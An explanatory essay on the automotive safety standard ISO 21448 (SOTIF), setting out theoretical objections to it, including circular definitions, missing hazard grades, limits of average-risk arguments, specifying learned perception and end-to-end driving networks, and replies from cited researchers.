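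Engineers have long complained about testing. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) cites interviews and focus groups with 26 experts in five countries, who named simulation, sensor models and the number and complexity of test cases among their main challenges. In Automotive IQ's *SOTIF in Practice*, a practitioner describes SOTIF as extending existing specification, testing and field observation to an open world that nobody can fully specify. That fits the other interviews, in which engineers struggle more with keeping the evidence up to date than with the idea of the standard.

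These difficulties are probably real, since people in different jobs reported them in different years, but how common they are is unknown. The samples are small, and Nouri and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional network. Much of the research also comes from Gothenburg, where Volvo Cars and two universities work closely together, so the studies are less independent than they look. None of the interviewers compared companies' safety cases with their crash rates, so the interviews cannot show whether a better argument leads to a safer car.

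## Theoretical objections to the standard

The engineers in those interviews struggled mainly with the work that ISO 21448 creates. The standard's theoretical critics argue that a maker could do all that work and still not know whether a car that relies on machine learning is safe enough. Some of their objections concern wording that ISO could easily change, while others would apply to any standard for machine-learned driving.

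### A circle in the definitions

The 2022 edition explains "hazardous behaviour" only through terms that depend on it, including "hazard". Putze and colleagues conclude that even SOTIF therefore has no clear definition.

The standard defines hazards and hazardous behaviour in terms of each other. In one example, a car keeps its usual distance behind a lorry with plates of ice on its roof, and no ice has fallen yet. The car is behaving hazardously if the short distance is a hazard, but the short distance is a hazard only if hazardous behaviour caused it. Two engineers could disagree about whether the car is behaving hazardously, and the standard would not settle the matter.

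Putze and colleagues start their repair from harm, which ISO 26262 defines independently as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard then no longer has to result from hazardous behaviour. Falling ice could injure people in a car that is too close, so the short distance is a hazard and failing to increase it is hazardous behaviour. ISO's own examples instead treat the collision as the hazard. An analyst who starts from the collision may overlook measures that work until just before it, such as emergency braking.

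The same injury can also come about in another way. The car swerves to avoid the falling ice, its collision avoidance stops the swerve because another vehicle is alongside, and the ice hits it anyway. With consistent terms, engineers can add up these routes:

$$P(H) \leq \sum P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T),$$

where $T$ is a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour, $E$ a hazardous event and $H$ the harm. If the short distance leads to an injury in one of 2 million journeys and the interrupted swerve in one of 20 million, the total is at most one in about 1.8 million. It could be lower, because one falling plate may belong to both routes and the sum counts it twice.

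A defender of the standard can reply that engineers recognise needless braking without a definition. Putze and colleagues report that Zhu's team noticed some of the inconsistencies, adapted the definitions and continued its work. The objection is correct, but two new definitions would largely answer it, and the second edition could include them. Until then, the circularity causes most trouble when companies exchange numbers. If a supplier counts short following distances as hazardous behaviour and the carmaker does not, their rates are not comparable.

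The standard equates the intended functionality with the specified functionality, but the specification can differ from what engineers intend, and both can differ from what society wants.

### Hazards without grades

ISO 26262 grades hazards so that engineers put more effort into the worse ones. They rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where a higher number is worse. The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers:

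| Total | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D, the strictest |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Quality management (QM), with no integrity level |

ISO 21448 does not assign risk levels to hazards as ISO 26262 does. Its initial risk evaluation leaves out exposure and covers only whether the hazard could injure someone and whether people can generally control it. The standard therefore gives the same instruction, to define an acceptance criterion, for a rare hazard that bruises people and a common one that kills them. Putze and colleagues call this a "regression" from ISO 26262 and find no general rationale for it in the standard. Aviation, by contrast, requires that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once per billion hours.

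The missing grades matter more because regulators rely on the standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, compliance with the standard is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment under a German regulation. Yet manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, and the binding objectives give little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

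The best reply is that a new technology needs a safety argument rather than a checklist. A table of required methods works only once an industry has learned which methods are enough, and nobody has that experience with learned perception. ISO 26262 is also less explicit than its integrity levels suggest. Salem and colleagues point out that it never states the acceptable risk behind those levels or how far its measures reduce the risk.

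Asking only whether a risk exists also has an advantage, because it keeps hazards under review that grading might drop. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyse a hands-off driving feature meant for motorways. In their example, a car on a similar road beside the motorway wrongly places itself on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. They rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, so ISO 26262 assigns no integrity level, but ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the residual risk. They assumed that this risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example shows only that grading can drop a hazard too early.

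Adding ASILs to ISO 21448 would not solve the problem either, as an example from BMW suggests. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one example, with illustrative numbers, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, always crashes if it does not react, and kills someone in a tenth of those crashes. If the limit is one death per billion hours, the tolerable probability of not reacting is

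$$p = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

or one in 2 million encounters. Yet the hazard's ratings total 8, which is only ASIL B. In IEC 61508, the general industrial standard that underlies ISO 26262, even the highest level corresponds to between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. An engineer who saw only the letter B would badly underestimate how reliable the car has to be.

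Werling and colleagues want a standard that ties integrity levels to failure rates and lets the maker set the acceptable risk separately. They also complain that ISO 21448 "stays vague" on how to turn a risk limit for the vehicle into performance targets for its components. ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill the gap, because it assumes those targets are already set, and its methods do not vary with the integrity level.

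The most serious objection in practice is that the standard does not require stronger evidence for deadlier hazards. It could do so without prescribing a fixed list of methods, which would be premature for a new technology. Without such a rule, a reviewer who finds an argument too weak can cite little in the text to support that judgment.

### More than a low average

Suppose automated cars cut road deaths from 100 to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths from 15 to 30. The cars would have a positive risk balance even though they put pedestrians at much greater risk. Koopman and the law professor William Widen discuss a similar case in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* and argue that low total risk is not enough to make a car acceptably safe.

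Koopman and Widen make a similar argument about careless driving. Tesla had to recall a driver assistance system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 9 km/h. Even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, they argue, the car would still be breaking the law by design. If it hit a pedestrian whom its sensors had missed, the maker could be liable for negligence.

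A vehicle with a good average safety record can still have a recurring defect. American regulators investigated one driver assistance system after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, and they have not historically accepted good overall performance as an excuse for such patterns. Some harm involves no crash. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. A car that stops when its software cannot determine how to proceed may avoid a collision but delay a fire engine.

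Koopman and Widen therefore propose that "acceptable" should mean that a system "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Low total risk would be one constraint, and others could cap the risk to pedestrians or rule out illegal manoeuvres. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 already covers part of this:

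| Concern | In ISO 21448 | Added by the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk shifted onto pedestrians | No known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users | Limits on patterns of harm across scenarios |
| Careless driving | "Unreasonable" depends on society's moral concepts | Explicit limits on behaviour, even if they raise the average risk |
| Recurring defects | Monitoring of vehicles in service | A pattern of losses counts as a risk |
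| Blocked fire engines | Harm means injury to people | Losses include property damage and costs to society |
| Leaving the operational design domain | The maker specifies the domain | The car must stay acceptably safe outside it |

The first row leaves a gap in the standard. Pedestrian deaths could double, with the increase spread over a thousand scenarios, without the risk in any one scenario looking unreasonable.

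A defender of the standard could reply that "society's moral concepts" is broad enough to include all these concerns. Koopman and Widen answer that makers who want to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading. Their answer is persuasive, but their own proposal has a similar weakness. It does not specify who counts as a stakeholder or what to do when stakeholders disagree, so the maker would probably still write most of the constraints.

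Practice now partly addresses these objections. Waymo has separate release criteria for vulnerable road users and for traffic law, and its crash record shows large reductions both overall and for pedestrians. But its cars also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, a defect that its average crash rate did not reveal.

### Specifying a pedestrian

According to Aslam and colleagues, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both presuppose exhaustive requirements, which nobody can write for learned perception. This makes it hard to distinguish the two kinds of functional insufficiency, performance insufficiency and insufficiency of specification. Suppose a detector misses a wheelchair user because its training data contained none. The carmaker may call this a performance insufficiency, because it asked for a detector that finds pedestrians. The supplier may call it an insufficiency of specification, because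 nobody asked for recordings of wheelchair users. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they make different companies responsible.

The objection overstates what ISO 21448 assumes, since the standard's definition of an insufficiency of specification allows for an incomplete specification. Koopman and Widen more accurately describe the standard as assuming that specifications can become complete enough before release. They doubt this assumption holds if rare hazards form a heavy tail.

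Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, dispute that machine learning is the main cause of the difficulty. They are replying to Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the development process in which engineers write requirements and later test against them. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open world, where developers cannot foresee every traffic situation, however they write the software. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as judging whether a dataset is sufficient, explaining a network's output, and preventing small changes in an image from causing large changes in the result.

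That answers the claim that learned perception is uniquely impossible to specify, but engineers still need something to test against. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that a survey of methods for specifying safety requirements for learned components did not address how to derive those requirements from the whole system's safety objectives.

One solution is to limit the detector's error instead of describing a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts" for this. If $x$ is the true state of the traffic and $e$ the environment, such as the light, the perception software reports $h(x,e)$. The contract $M(x)$ is the set of reports that are allowed in that state, and engineers have to show that

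$$h(x,e) \in M(x)$$

over a chosen range of states and environments. They also have to show that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every report in the set. For example, a contract might allow a reported distance up to 3 metres longer than the true one. If the software reports 33 metres, the obstacle could be only 30 metres away, so the controller brakes for 30.

Contracts handle measurement errors better than missed objects. If a contract had to allow the perception system to report an empty lane when a pedestrian was in it, any such report could be wrong, and the car could never drive at speed. A contract also holds only for the chosen environments, so unknown conditions remain a problem.

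Engineers can also extend the specification as they find failures. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) does this for a simulated car that should brake for pedestrians. In 25 runs with fixed weather, the car's detector was unreliable for both adults and children. Further experiments that varied one factor at a time showed that size was an obstacle to detection. In fog, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. Engineers can then replace a vague goal such as "detect pedestrians" with separate requirements for children and for fog. However, the fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and the method reveals only the weaknesses that somebody thinks to test.

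The specification objection rules out a complete description of a pedestrian, but ISO 21448 requires only measurable error limits and evidence from conditions like those on the road. The blurred line between insufficient specification and insufficient performance matters less for safety than for contracts between companies, because the standard requires makers to address both.

### One network from camera to path

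Much of the guidance in ISO 21448 assumes that a car first works out what is around it and then decides what to do. End-to-end systems weaken this assumption, because engineers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving as one. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic systems, in which a single model turns sensor data directly into driving commands, from modular end-to-end systems, which have separate parts for perception and planning that are trained together.

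A monolithic system does not have to produce a list of detected objects. Without one, engineers cannot count missed pedestrians, insert artificial perception errors into a simulation, or draw separate branches for sensing and planning in a cause tree. Kou and colleagues note that ordinary system-theoretic process analysis treats such a model as one controller, which obscures the hazards inside it.

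The loss of structure also makes testing more expensive. Werling and colleagues consider three independent channels, using camera, lidar and radar, where the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for luck, the team estimates each failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by 1,002. The probability that at least two channels fail together is then

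$$p \approx \frac{1 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 3}{1{,}002^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Testing only the complete system would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

As in a cause tree, the calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and road spray can obscure a camera and a lidar at the same time. Separate channels therefore may not reduce the amount of testing needed, but a single network that combines all the sensors cannot reduce it this way at all.

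Researchers disagree about how much structure end-to-end systems remove. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) expects the current method of assuring modules separately to reach its limits in fully autonomous driving, and proposes an architecture that combines end-to-end learning with modules that engineers can still interpret and debug. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that such systems are end-to-end because their parts are trained towards the final driving behaviour, not "because they remove structure".

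If a driving system keeps separate modules, engineers can analyse them. Kou and colleagues applied an extended process analysis to a level 3 motorway function, covering its perception, navigation and planning modules as well as data collection, training, verification and deployment. They identified unsafe actions that an analysis of the finished car alone would mostly miss, such as leaving relevant scenes out of the training environment. But they studied only a modular system, and listing a possible hazard does not show how often it occurs.

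Another reply is to divide up the safety argument instead of the network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) does this for an end-to-end vehicle and makes counterarguments an explicit part of the safety case. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Their example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator and takes instructions in ordinary language. They consider nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and argue that the model must accept safe instructions and reject dangerous ones, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

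Such instructions create hazards that conventional perception tests would not cover. But the argument also includes the claim that SimLingo processes its camera information properly. A safety case can state that claim without dividing the network into parts, although someone still has to show that it is true.

ISO 21448 still applies despite the end-to-end objection, because the standard defines hazards and acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. However, an end-to-end design removes some of the evidence that is easiest to gather. A maker with a monolithic network has to either test the complete car far more, which brings back the problem of infeasible mileage, or add an independent system that can detect obstacles and brake. An independent system would be easier to test separately, but the maker would also have to show that it does not brake unnecessarily too often.
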